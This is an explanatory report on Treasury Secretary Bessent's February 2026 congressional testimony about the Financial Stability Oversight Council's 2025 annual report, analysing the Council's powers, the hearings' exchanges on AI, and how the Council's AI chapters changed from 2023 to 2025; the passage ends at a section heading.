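# Artificial intelligence as a US financial stability priority: Treasury Secretary Bessent's February 2026 testimony

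## The Financial Stability Oversight Council and its powers

On 4 February 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that artificial intelligence (AI) was one of four focus areas in the latest annual report of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, which is made up of financial regulators. *Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent* lists the other three areas as the Treasury market, cybersecurity and the modernization of bank regulation. Bessent presented the same report to the Senate Banking Committee the next day (*Statement of Secretary Scott K. H. Bessent*, 2026). How much AI's inclusion matters depends on the Council's powers, which are more limited than its name suggests.

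### Why Congress created a council

Congress created the Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rewrote much of US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), critics of the old system had two main complaints. The first was that each regulator watched its own kind of firm and none was responsible for monitoring the financial system as a whole. The second was that some firms that made the crisis worse, such as the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, were not regulated as banks and did not face the same federal safety rules.

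Some people wanted a single new regulator for the whole system. Congress instead took up a Treasury proposal from 2009 and brought the existing regulators together under the Treasury Secretary. Section 112 of the Act, now the U.S. Code's *Council authority*, gives this body three purposes:

1. To identify risks to US financial stability that could come from large, interconnected banking groups or other financial companies, or from outside the financial sector altogether.
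2. To promote market discipline, by ending the expectation that the government will shield investors and creditors from losses when such a company fails.
3. To respond to emerging threats to the stability of the financial system.

The Council's mandate includes risks from outside the financial sector, which matters for AI. Chip makers and data-center builders are not financial companies, but the Council is responsible for identifying problems at these companies that could spread to banks.

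### Who sits on it

The Council has fifteen members, ten of whom vote: the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal agencies, and an independent insurance expert whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms for a six-year term. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration supervise banks or credit unions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversee markets. The other two agencies are the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

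Five more members advise the council but do not vote. They are the directors of Treasury's Office of Financial Research and Federal Insurance Office, and three state officials, one each for insurance, banking and securities.

An agency head casts the agency's vote on the Council alone, even at the SEC and the CFTC, where a commission decides the agency's own business. The Treasury Secretary calls the meetings and in practice sets the agenda, and many decisions require the Secretary's approval. The Congressional Research Service sees a risk in this arrangement because it gives the Treasury a formal way to press its agenda on agencies that Congress meant to be independent. Agencies have rarely resisted openly, perhaps because they agree on the merits or because the President picks both their heads and the Secretary.

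*The Annual Report of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026), a House Financial Services Committee staff memo for the February hearing, records that FSOC unanimously approved its 2025 report on 11 December 2025. The attendance list in FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) covers nine of the ten voting seats and includes no independent insurance expert. By mid-July 2026, Kevin Warsh had replaced Jerome Powell in the Federal Reserve's seat and Michael Selig had replaced Caroline Pham in the CFTC's, according to the attendance list in the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

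### The report and the hearing

Congress requires the Council's annual report to cover the Council's activities, significant market and regulatory developments and their effect on stability, and potential emerging threats. The report must list any firms or payment systems the Council has designated for stricter oversight, with its reasons, and any recommendations it has made to settle disputes between agencies over who regulates what. It must also recommend ways to strengthen markets, promote market discipline and maintain investor confidence.

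None of this mentions technology, but the Council can address AI as a threat to financial stability or in a recommendation to improve the "integrity, efficiency, competitiveness, and stability" of US markets. Because that phrase lists efficiency and competitiveness alongside stability, a Secretary who wants the Council to promote AI as well as monitor it has some statutory basis.

Each voting member must also send Congress a signed statement that either affirms that regulators, the wider government and private firms are doing everything reasonable to keep the financial system stable, or sets out what more they should do. In FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), nine members signed a joint statement asking for more. They mainly asked for people to carry out the report's recommendations and for agencies to keep enforcing the law, so the statement gives Congress little that isn't already in the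 report.

The same section of the Act requires the chair to testify. After the Council submits the report, the chair "shall appear" before the House and Senate committees at an annual hearing to discuss the Council's activities and plans and answer questions. Bessent's appearances in February 2026 therefore fulfilled a standing obligation, and neither committee had called a special hearing on AI. However, the Congressional Research Service noted in November 2025 that neither committee had scheduled the testimony every year in recent years.

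### What counts as financial stability

Congress created the Council to protect financial stability but never defined it. The term usually means that credit, payments and markets keep working under stress. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads and disrupts the whole financial system.

Suppose a bank has invested its depositors' money in long-term bonds, and the bonds lose value because interest rates rise. Depositors get nervous and withdraw their money. To pay them, the bank sells bonds at a loss, which pushes the price down further. A second bank that holds the same bonds now looks weak too, and its depositors start to withdraw their money, even if the two banks owe each other nothing.

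FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), guidance proposed in March, provides a more exact test. It defines a "risk to U.S. financial stability" as the potential for an event, act or development to impair lending or markets badly enough to do "significant damage" to the broader economy. The definition includes "act" to cover deliberate attacks by governments or criminals. To assess a risk, the Council's staff would ask what shock could set it off, which weaknesses the shock would hit, how the harm would spread to other firms and markets, how large the effects on the financial system would be, and whether the damage would reach the wider economy, for example by cutting off credit to businesses.

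These questions exclude many AI problems. If a faulty lending model costs one bank a lot of money, that is a problem for the bank and its supervisor. It becomes a financial stability concern only if the harm can spread, for example because many banks bought the same model.

Bessent wants to define financial stability more broadly. In a letter at the front of the 2025 report, he wrote that stability also depends on long-term economic growth and on economic security, which means secure domestic production and reliable access to the resources that support living standards. Under the March proposal, the Council would likewise treat undue regulatory burdens that constrain growth as a potential risk to stability. On this view, regulators have to consider whether their own rules are holding AI back, since that could count as a risk, as well as the traditional question of whether AI could start or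 spread a crisis.

In the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability and Economic Growth* (2026), published a week after the hearings, economist Marc Labonte questioned the link between growth and stability. Labonte wrote that long-run growth may well make the system safer, but that many crises followed short-run booms in which credit or asset prices rose too fast, as before 1929 and 2008. The dotcom crash is a counterexample, since a mild recession followed without much financial instability. Financial firms keep the profits when a gamble pays off and can leave part of the loss to deposit insurance or a government rescue, so lighter rules may encourage more gambling. Labonte agreed with Bessent that bad regulation can backfire by pushing risk into places regulators cannot see or by steering every firm into the same investments. That supports better rules but does not show that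 faster growth makes a financial system safe.

### Monitoring, recommending, designating

Congress gave the Council fourteen duties, and most of them come down to collecting information, watching markets, sharing what it learns and making recommendations.

For monitoring, the Council relies on its member agencies and on the Office of Financial Research, which can require banking groups and other financial companies to submit data. The Council and the research office are both small. In fiscal year 2024 the Council had the equivalent of 36 full-time employees and a budget of $11 million, while the research office had 162 employees and a budget of $119 million. For fiscal 2026 the Treasury proposed cutting the research office's staff from 196 to 72. On 29 September 2026 the Council approved its own fiscal 2027 budget of $9.3 million, according to the Treasury notice *Financial Stability Oversight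 Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

The Council's recommendations are not binding, and most appear in its annual report. Section 120 of the Act sets out a more formal process, in which the Council seeks public comment before recommending that an agency tighten its rules, but the agency can still decline. As of November 2025, the Council had used section 120 once, in 2012, for money market funds. The SEC's chair had reportedly asked the Council to step in because a majority of the commissioners would not vote for reforms, though the SEC did later adopt them. Where no agency has the authority to act, the Council can recommend legislation to Congress, but Congress has not acted on the recommendations it has received.

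Designation is the strongest of the Council's regular powers. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, it can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal court overturned its designation, partly because the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress or what designation would cost the company. The Council had released the other three by October 2018. The Federal Reserve never finished writing the special standards for these companies, so none of the four had to meet them.

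There is no public record that the Council has started to designate another company since 2014, and the March 2026 proposal would make designation harder. The Council would first try to address risky activities through existing regulators. It would designate a company only after weighing the costs against the benefits and estimating the company's chance of distress, and only if the threat was of "severe" damage to the economy. In July 2026 the Council was still working on a final version of the proposal.

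The power also covers only financial companies, which limits its use for AI. The Council may identify a cloud provider or an AI developer as a source of risk, but however many banks depend on that company, the Council cannot use this power to put it under Federal Reserve supervision unless it is a financial company.

The Council has a few other powers with legal force. It can designate payment and clearing systems for stricter risk management, and eight have had that status since 2012. It can set aside a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and its members can allow the Federal Reserve to restrict a very large bank that poses a grave threat. It had used neither of the last two powers by November 2025.

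The Council cannot write the rules that banks follow or send examiners into a bank. Even when it needs more information to decide whether to designate a company, it has to ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company. Any rules on a bank's use of AI come from the bank's regulators.

### What happens when the Council names a priority

In its 2025 report, the Council uses the verbs "recommends", "encourages", "endorses" and "supports". It recommends that its member agencies use a new staff group to look for uses of AI, obstacles to its adoption and risks from it. Bessent went further at the December 2025 meeting, where, according to the minutes, he "encouraged" agencies to eliminate regulations that might discourage financial firms from experimenting with AI.

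The report ties the recent rise in adoption partly to generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. It also points to "agentic" AI, meaning systems that take actions to pursue a goal with some independence from their users. Banks and their supervisors already worry about model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused.

Even if the Federal Reserve or the Comptroller of the Currency agrees with Bessent, it must change its own rules or guidance through its own procedures. Neither faces a legal penalty for disagreeing and leaving them unchanged, but both may face political pressure because the president appoints the agency heads.

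The Council's past warnings have a poor record of prompting action. Its 2022 annual report included a text box on the danger that rising interest rates posed to banks, insurers and pension funds. Regulators took no public action before the following spring, when three of the four largest bank failures in US history occurred, in good part because of interest rates. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Council most often tells agencies to monitor a problem or to continue what they are already doing. Exceptions include the capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the Council proposed informally and the government adopted.

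The Council can also drop priorities when its chair changes. Climate change was a major focus under Bessent's predecessor, Janet Yellen, and the Council created two committees for it. The Council disbanded both in September 2025, under Bessent. Cybersecurity has remained a priority under every administration.

The March 2026 proposal would put some added pressure on agencies. The Council could vote to notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask it to reply in writing by a set date with proposed steps and a timetable. The Council still could not order the agency to take those steps.

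## What Bessent told the House and Senate in February 2026

Bessent gave both committees the same prepared statement, apart from the greeting. Only two sentences concern AI, and they come near the end of an argument about regulation in general. That argument helps explain how he answered members' questions about AI.

### The prepared statement

Bessent began by criticizing what he called "regulation by reflex". He argued that regulators too often act only after a crisis, like a hazmat team cleaning up a spill it should have prevented. His example was the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history, all in 2023. He blamed President Biden's bank regulators, who he said had worried about climate change, banks' reputations and questions of management while the real dangers grew. He may be partly right, but regulators had also failed to act on the Council's 2022 warning about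 interest rates.

Bessent also said that regulation by reflex produces too many rules, which can lead to economic stagnation, and that stagnation is "itself, a threat to financial stability". He warned agencies against trying to build a risk-free financial system, which would bring "the stability of the graveyard". In his view, the Council should look for weaknesses that could lead to a systemic crisis and encourage private firms to fix them before it recommends new regulation. It should also help its members avoid or cut back rules that discourage lending, investment and innovation. For AI, this would mean relying first on the controls that banks and their suppliers set up themselves.

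In Bessent's view, the Council's aims are economic growth and economic security. Growth strengthens the balance sheets of households, businesses and banks, so fewer of them default. Economic security, he said, leaves the country less vulnerable to outside shocks and broken supply chains. Labonte, writing for the Congressional Research Service a week later, pointed out that higher incomes improve household balance sheets only if people save some of the added income. A bubble can also make weak balance sheets look strong for a while. Labonte mentioned AI as a current case in which people disagree about whether there is a bubble.

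Bessent then turned to the four focus areas. The first was the market for US government debt, which he wants to keep the deepest and most liquid in the world. The second was cybersecurity. Foreign governments and criminal groups keep attacking financial institutions, and the Council supports more information sharing, joint monitoring and practice exercises. It also wants firms to manage the cyber risks that come from the outside companies they depend on, such as cloud and software providers. The third was modernizing bank regulation, with more attention to material risks and less burden on community banks.

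AI was the fourth priority Bessent listed. He said the Council is "prioritizing the responsible use of artificial intelligence to strengthen financial stability". It is working with public and private partners, some of them abroad, to make the system more resilient "while closely monitoring emerging risks". The stated priority is to use AI, and monitoring appears only in a subordinate clause. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are a threat he wants to protect the system from. He did not mention AI under cybersecurity or hacking under AI, but he repeatedly connected the two when answering questions.

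Bessent closed by saying that earlier reports had treated nearly every major market as a vulnerability, and that the Council was now "tuning out the white noise". A shorter list should make each item on it more significant. But the Council was also publishing less. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of 12 February the Council had released no reports on financial stability topics under Bessent apart from the annual one.

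### How much of the hearings concerned AI

Bessent told the House and Senate very little about AI in February 2026. The House hearing in C-SPAN's *The Hearing Room Treasury Secy. Bessent Testifies on U.S. Economy* (2026) lasts well over three hours, and the exchanges that touch on AI add up to perhaps ten or fifteen minutes. None of the twelve posts in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent House testimony*, live coverage by the banking trade paper American Banker, is about AI.

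Democrats asked mostly about prices and tariffs. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Bessent whether he had once written to investors that "tariffs are inflationary". He said no. Sean Casten of Illinois later quoted the letter, dated January 2024, and Bessent said he wanted to correct his answer if he had been mistaken. Other members asked about the Federal Reserve's independence, which Bessent said he supports for monetary policy, and about President Trump's proposal to cap credit card interest at 10% for a year. Hussein (2026), in *Scott Bessent trolls Democrats during testimony*, reported for the Associated Press that the hearing "devolved into insults several times".

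A few questions concerned the Council's own work. Young Kim, a California Republican, asked whether to expect new guidance in 2026 on designating nonbank companies. Bessent said yes, and the Council proposed it in March.

In the Senate the next day, Chairman Tim Scott opened with affordability, growth and the GENIUS Act, a law on the digital dollars known as stablecoins. The remarks published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott, Treasury Secretary Bessent Discuss Affordability at Annual Report Hearing* (2026) do not mention AI. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked Bessent to promise that nobody would sue or investigate Kevin Warsh, then Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, for failing to cut interest rates. Bessent replied that this was up to the president (ABC News, 2026).

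### The AI questions in the House

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, expected AI to bring large gains for customers and regulators, but said that banks' dependence on a small number of vendors causes problems. He asked how the Council was encouraging adoption and competition, and what Congress should do. Bessent replied that in fast technology cycles "the technology gets ahead of the regulation", so everyone had to work together to keep the two in step. He added that AI gives hostile governments and independent attackers more tools, but said nothing about vendors or competition.

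Gottheimer then asked about the Treasury's own security. Bessent described tabletop exercises, in which officials and private firms talk through what would happen if an attacker got into the system. He also said that hackers, who the Treasury believes were working for a foreign state, had broken into the department before he arrived.

Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked what the administration was doing about cybersecurity at the financial regulators after breaches at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bessent said that new threats were constantly being assessed and that firms had shared their best practices at a large conference at the Treasury. Neither man mentions AI in C-SPAN's captions of the exchange, though news reports grouped it with the exchanges on AI.

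French Hill, the committee's Republican chairman, asked Bessent for a philosophy of overseeing AI in finance. Hill saw great promise in it for customer service, fighting fraud and complying with banking and securities rules. Bessent talked about better service and security. On service, he hoped AI would shorten waiting times for taxpayers at the Internal Revenue Service. He described security as "alerting everyone to the risk of what is going on". He offered to work with Congress so that the technology "does not move too far ahead of the legislation". Bessent said little about supervision, and the tax service was an odd example for a question about banks.

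It is also hard to reconcile with the prepared statement. If technology is moving faster than regulation, one remedy is to write new rules, but Bessent had just asked the Council to try other things first. Another is to repeal old rules that AI has made obsolete, which fits the statement better. He did not tell Gottheimer or Hill which remedy he had in mind.

Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, was more sceptical. He said the Council's 2024 report had warned about AI systems too complex to explain and about bias in credit decisions, while the 2025 report was about removing regulatory obstacles, and asked what had changed. Bessent said the Council's job is financial stability and that it wants to use AI to make the system more resilient. Lynch pressed him on people who apply for credit and never learn why the AI turned them down. Bessent conceded that this "could be a concern" but said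 the Council did not treat it as a financial stability priority.

This was his clearest answer on AI in either hearing. It fits the definition he gave about ten minutes later, that financial stability analysis looks for weaknesses that could disrupt other sectors and cause significant losses across the financial system, since one unexplained refusal does neither. But if many banks rely on similar models that nobody can explain, the banks and their examiners may not notice that the models are all misjudging the same kind of borrower, and the banks would then take losses at the same time. Bessent did not address that possibility in his answer.

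Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was worried about how AI is financed. The companies building it often invest in one another. In circular financing, a supplier or large customer funds or guarantees a company whose purchases or capacity it depends on. Foster called the result a bubble and complained that Bessent had sent a dismissive reply to a letter about it from committee Democrats in November. He asked how many people were working on the problem. Bessent said it was a job for all the agencies. He said he could answer 2,000, but that would be wrong, since some people might spend an hour a day on it and others 80 hours a week. He promised to send a reply. Senate Democrats had already asked the Council's AI working group, the staff group announced in the 2025 report, to investigate AI debt, and wanted confirmation by 13 February, according to FindKnowDo's *Senate Democrats Demand Investigation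 into AI Debt Risks*.

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, raised fraud against households. Bessent agreed that AI was "a blessing and a curse". He said that with careful management it could reduce losses from scams, but it would also let criminals pull off bigger ones. Lawler then asked how the Council was assessing banks' reliance on a few cloud and AI companies, any of which could suffer an outage or a cyberattack. This was arguably the House AI question closest to the Council's job, because a failure at one supplier could hit many banks at once, but time ran out before Bessent could answer. Time also ran out before he could answer Nikema Williams, a Georgia Democrat who asked what regulators should do about AI that makes lending discrimination worse. Hill asked for written answers to members' questions by 11 March.

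### "Gradual" and "robust"

At the Senate hearing, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate AI Caucus, asked about the "biggest impediments" that keep banks from adopting AI responsibly, especially for compliance, fraud detection and risk management. According to FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for 'robust' use of AI in banking* (2026), Bessent answered that there was still "a great amount of learning to do", so regulators and private firms were introducing AI together "in a gradual way". He said the eventual result would be "robust usage", the phrase that came to stand for his position. He called AI a great tool but also a risk in the hands of state and non-state actors, and said that the Treasury and the agencies were "pushing very hard".

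Rounds then asked about an AI sandbox, which lets a firm test an AI tool for a limited time under relaxed rules while regulators watch. Bessent called this a "very interesting option", said it was under consideration and offered to work with Rounds's staff, but he stopped short of endorsing the sandbox bill Rounds had introduced the previous July. The House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* names Hill and Gottheimer among the bill's sponsors in the House.

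Rounds had asked what was holding banks back, but Bessent did not name any rule, regulator or cost. He seems to have meant that banks should bring in AI step by step ("gradual"), learning as they go and staying in touch with their regulators, until they use it widely ("robust"). "Robust usage" sounds more like extensive use than reliable tools, although engineers call a system robust if it keeps working under unusual conditions, which would be a useful standard for a bank's AI.

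Bessent gave no dates or stages, so "gradual" could mean two years or ten. He did not say what tests an AI tool should pass before a bank relies on it more heavily, or whether some uses, such as approving loans or moving customers' money, should stay off limits for now. Nor did he say at either hearing whether a bank needs anyone's permission to start. The same answer ends with officials "pushing very hard", so it is also unclear how much restraint "gradual" implies.

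The best evidence on who decides comes from Bessent's answer to a question about bank supervision. In the House, Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin asked him how he had moved the Treasury towards lighter, better-tailored supervision. Bessent replied that he had "convening power" and that the bank regulators would do the actual work. The same division applies to AI, because the Council can't write rules for banks. That may be one reason he was so vague, since he could hardly have promised a timetable that the Federal Reserve and the other regulators would have to set.

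### What the news reports made of it

FedScoop's headline, which used "robust" and "gradual", stayed close to Bessent's words. Other coverage departed further from them. *AI emerges as new risk for US financial system*, a report on the Senate hearing by the Indian news agency IANS, begins by calling AI "a priority risk" and adds that regulators are "stepping up oversight" of its use. It later quotes the sentence about prioritizing responsible use, which doesn't support that opening. Lofchie's legal news summary, *Treasury Secretary Links Financial Stability to Growth*, first lists the AI area as "responsibly leveraging artificial intelligence" and in the next paragraph as "overseeing artificial intelligence".

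Because the Council named the responsible use of AI as a priority, the likelier next step was a search for rules that get in the way of that use. If it had named AI itself as a priority risk, its members would probably have been collecting data on banks' exposure to AI and preparing closer supervision. Bessent acknowledged dangers, above all from hackers, and promised monitoring, but he announced no new oversight of AI in the prepared statement or in any of these exchanges.

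IANS's report on the House hearing, *AI emerges as new financial stability test for US*, attributes to Bessent a warning that heavy reliance on a few AI vendors could amplify the damage from a cyberattack or technical failure. His prepared statement contains no such warning, and neither do C-SPAN's captions, although the captions have some gaps. It was Gottheimer and Lawler who brought up the concentration of AI vendors.

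## The artificial intelligence chapter of the Council's 2025 annual report

When Bessent told Congress that the Council was prioritizing the responsible use of AI, he was summarizing about three pages of the annual report. Section 3.4, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability", mostly describes what AI can do for financial firms and their regulators. It has one paragraph on risks and ends with four recommendations, only one of which gives anyone a new task.

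### The definition

FSOC takes its definition of AI from federal law, which describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The Council's 2024 report used the same definition but cited an executive order by President Biden, while the 2025 report cites one by President Trump.

The definition is broad enough to cover an AI agent that trades shares on its own, and probably also a credit-scoring formula from the 1990s. In its 2023 report, the Council conceded that some statistical techniques that analysts have used for decades "could arguably be considered a form of AI". The 2025 chapter distinguishes deep learning, which finds complex patterns in large data sets, from language models, generative AI and AI agents, but its recommendations refer only to AI in general. A bank examiner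 who wants to encourage "responsible adoption" therefore gets no guidance on whether a fraud filter and an agent that moves customers' money need the same care.

### What firms and regulators can do with it

In lending, the main idea is to use alternative data. Lenders usually judge applicants by their credit history, which people who have never borrowed don't have. An AI model can analyze the money going in and out of an applicant's account instead. The Council expects this to bring credit to more people and perhaps to make lending decisions faster, cheaper and more accurate. For support, it cites a joint statement that five regulators issued in December 2019.

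Asset managers can use AI to prepare tailored advice, gauge market sentiment, test strategies against different market scenarios, and place and execute orders. Insurers use it to model catastrophes, price policies and process claims. Firms of all kinds use it for compliance and risk management, such as managing capital and detecting fraud and other illicit activity.

The Council gives as much attention to regulators' own use of AI. One member agency used machine learning to look for errors in the reports that firms file, and got better data with fewer false alarms and much less manual checking. Some foreign regulators use generative AI to scan for new risks, run stress tests and simulate parts of a bank failure. Other agencies are trying to build early warning systems for financial crises. These systems bear most directly on financial stability, because a supervisor who spots a weak bank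 sooner has more time to act. The Council cites two academic papers in support of them but describes no case in which one warned a supervisor in time.

The chapter also gives no figures on how many US banks use AI or what they use it for. Without this baseline, it will be hard to tell later whether making AI a priority had any effect.

The Council treats community banks as a special case. They could use AI to serve local customers, but many lack the money to build or buy the tools, the large and varied data to develop them, and the pay and career prospects to attract specialists. Financial technology companies can help, but the banks then depend on tools they do not fully control. Yet none of the Council's four AI recommendations mentions community banks.

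### Where the numbers come from

The Council reports that generative AI and language models raise worker productivity by 12 to 56 percent and the quality of work by up to 40 percent. It cites an OECD paper from June 2025 and a field experiment on knowledge workers that Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in September 2023. These gains are for individual workers. If a bank's analysts write memos 30 percent faster, the bank doesn't automatically earn 30 percent more, and it may be no safer.

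Senate Democrats cited a much gloomier finding in a January 2026 letter to Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They wrote that, according to MIT researchers, 95% of companies had seen no measurable return from their generative AI investments. Both findings could be right, since one is about how people work and the other is about what companies earn. Both also predate the AI systems of late 2026, so they are poor guides to what banks can gain now.

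The Council also reports that companies worldwide invested $252 billion in AI in 2024, citing Stanford University's AI Index and a United Nations technology report. The total is not specific to finance and does not measure returns. The Council treats it as a sign that the market expects AI to become the dominant frontier technology. That is a fair reading, but heavy investment based on high expectations is also typical of a bubble, so the figure could also be cited as a sign of risk.

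The third figure is the weakest. The Council writes that an agency used AI in its fraud detection, "resulting in" the prevention and recovery of over $4 billion in improper payments. Its source is an October 2024 Treasury press release whose title credits "enhanced fraud detection processes, including machine learning AI". AI was therefore one part of the effort, but the Council's wording makes it sound responsible for the whole sum. Preventing and recovering improper payments is useful but has little to do with whether banks are sound. The Treasury also achieved this in fiscal year 2024, before Bessent arrived and under the approach he has criticized.

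The Council writes that chief executives expect AI to have significant effects in three to ten years. This is the closest the chapter comes to a timetable, and it is relevant to what Bessent later told the Senate about "gradual" adoption. The estimate comes from a Goldman Sachs article published in May 2024, 19 months before the Council approved the report.

### The paragraph on risks

The risk paragraph has two sentences. In the first, the Council asks for monitoring to ensure that agencies understand, and financial institutions manage, misuse by malicious actors and "national security, cyber, or other unanticipated risks", but it does not explain how agencies can understand risks they have not anticipated.

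In the second sentence, the Council more specifically recommends that financial institutions monitor and manage their exposure to AI-related companies, because the prices of those companies depend on expectations of strong future earnings. If earnings fall short, a bank that has lent to a data-center builder could lose money even if the bank doesn't use AI. The Council also recommends that its members keep monitoring AI's effects on financial institutions, the job market, the wider economy and households' finances. The chapter does not explain how job losses would become a financial problem, but presumably people who lose their jobs to AI could fall behind on their loans.

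Neither sentence contains an amount, a threshold or a date, and the Council does not estimate how much banks have lent to AI companies. The Council also discusses AI risk outside section 3.4, but nearly all of that discussion concerns hacking and fraud. The cybersecurity chapter describes in more detail how attackers use AI to write malicious code, personalize phishing messages and imitate trusted people's voices and faces.

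### Four recommendations

The report's executive summary promises "actionable policy recommendations" for each priority. The AI chapter has these four:

1. **Use the working group.** The Council recommends that member agencies use its AI working group to look for ways AI can make the financial system more resilient. The group will also monitor risks, identify valuable uses of AI that agencies can adapt, and host discussions with firms about rules that impede responsible adoption. This is partly checkable. Anyone can find out whether the discussions took place (they did, in spring 2026), but the Council set no deadline and did not require the group to publish anything.
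2. **Foster adoption.** The Council supports its members' efforts to foster responsible adoption by the firms they regulate, including by demonstrating that AI can improve performance and support growth. This isn't checkable, because it endorses whatever the agencies are already doing and does not define "responsible".
3. **Keep cooperating.** The Council supports continued cooperation led by the Treasury, a committee of financial regulators that deals with infrastructure, and an industry coordinating council. One could check whether they still meet, but not whether the meetings achieve anything.
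4. **Keep talking to other countries.** The Council supports continued engagement with foreign counterparts on the risks and benefits of AI in finance. Again, a single meeting would satisfy it.

The Council makes a more exact recommendation in the cybersecurity chapter, and readers will be able to check whether it is carried out. The Council recommends that Congress pass a law giving the Federal Housing Finance Agency adequate power to examine the outside companies that serve the firms it regulates.

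The Council may have had firmer plans for AI than it published. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on December 11, 2025* (2025), staff presented "deliverables" for the AI working group in the closed part of the meeting, but the readout doesn't list them. In the open part, Lise Kruse, North Dakota's bank regulator and a nonvoting member, said that financial firms would benefit from baseline expectations for managing AI risk that don't depend on a particular technology. The Council approved the report without adding her suggestion to its recommendations.

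### What the 2023 and 2024 reports warned about

The Council first named AI as a vulnerability in its 2023 report (Lee (2024), in *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council*). The Council warned then that AI could create new risks if firms and regulators did not supervise it properly, according to Insurance Journal.

The Council's main worry in 2023 was "black box" models, whose users cannot tell how they reach their results. Such a model might be biased or wrong without anyone noticing. The Council also warned that generative AI can produce convincing false statements, known as hallucinations. It recommended monitoring AI so that oversight would "keep up with or stay ahead of emerging risks". American Banker's *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI* reported that Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, went further at the meeting,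 warning that firms relying on the same underlying model or data could start to make the same decisions and "may not even know it".

A year later, the Financial Stability Oversight Council made this idea part of its own analysis. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) explains that if several banks and funds buy AI models from one vendor, or train their own on similar data, their credit assessments may be wrong in the same way and their trading models may all sell at the same time. In a crisis, this herding could make prices swing more widely and make it harder for firms to raise cash. The Council added that small banks were the least able to check their vendors' methods, and that if a vendor failed, its customers might not be able to replace it.

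The table compares the AI chapters of the three reports.

| Risk | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models nobody can explain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bias in lending | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hallucinations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Herding | No | Yes | No |
| Reliance on a few AI vendors | No | Yes | Only as a difficulty for small firms |
| Attackers using AI | No | Yes | Briefly; more in the cybersecurity chapter |
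| Corrupted training data | No | Yes | Only in the cybersecurity chapter |
| Exposure to highly valued AI companies | No | No | Yes |
| Effects on jobs and households | No | No | Yes |

The Council thus dropped the risks that come from how AI models work and added risks that come from AI's effect on the economy. The additions are an improvement, because the earlier AI chapters covered the use of AI in finance but not what would happen to banks if the AI industry got into trouble. The 2025 Council also asked the working group to monitor AI adoption "both within and outside the financial services sector", a wider brief than in 2024.

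Leaving out herding is harder to defend. Under the Council's own test, a danger matters to financial stability if it can spread, and herding was the clearest account in any of the three reports of how a flaw in AI could do that. A smaller edit to a warning about cyberattacks had a similar effect. In 2024, the Council wrote that attackers could corrupt an AI system's data at any stage of development, and could do so at many firms at once. The 2025 cybersecurity chapter repeats the warning but omits the point about many firms, which had made it a concern for the whole financial system.

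The Council now sees opportunities in some things it used to treat as difficulties. In 2024, it warned that AI's varied and less structured data was harder for firms to manage. In the 2025 chapter, it describes the use of unusual data in lending as a way to reach new borrowers. Both can be true of the same model, but the chapter mentions only the benefit.

The Council's treatment of existing rules changed most. In 2023, it reminded firms that rules on risk management and fair lending covered AI like any other technology. In 2025, it wanted firms to help identify rules that get in the way. According to FSOC's minutes, Bessent told the December meeting that old rules discourage experiments with AI if it is unclear how they apply or if compliance seems too burdensome. The 2023 report gives him some support, because it is inconsistent about whether existing requirements cover AI. Its main text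 states that they "also apply to AI", while its recommendations state only that they "may apply". However, the usual remedy for an unclear rule is to clarify it, much as Kruse proposed, whereas Bessent asked agencies to eliminate rules that might be discouraging experimentation.

In his letter at the front of the 2025 report, Bessent calls the Council's AI working group new, but the 2024 report mentions a Council AI Working Group that had spent the previous year identifying risks. Either the Council started a new group under the same name or it gave the existing group a different job.

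The last two recommendations in the 2025 report come almost word for word from the 2024 report. One is to work with other countries, which the Council wanted to do in 2024 because shocks from abroad could hit the US financial system. The 2025 version leaves out that reason.

The older reports were not much more demanding, though. When the 2023 report came out, Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that it was not enough to draft reports on AI and cloud computing and that "we must also act", according to Orrick's *FSOC report highlights AI, climate, banking, and fintech risks; CFPB comments* (2023). Most of the work over the next year was further research, including a Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity, a public request for information and a multi-day conference on AI risks. In its 2024 report, the Council recommended that agencies "continue to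 monitor" AI in finance so that they could update their policies, and supported building expertise on systemic risks, but set no deadline for either.

### Fourteen topics, four priorities

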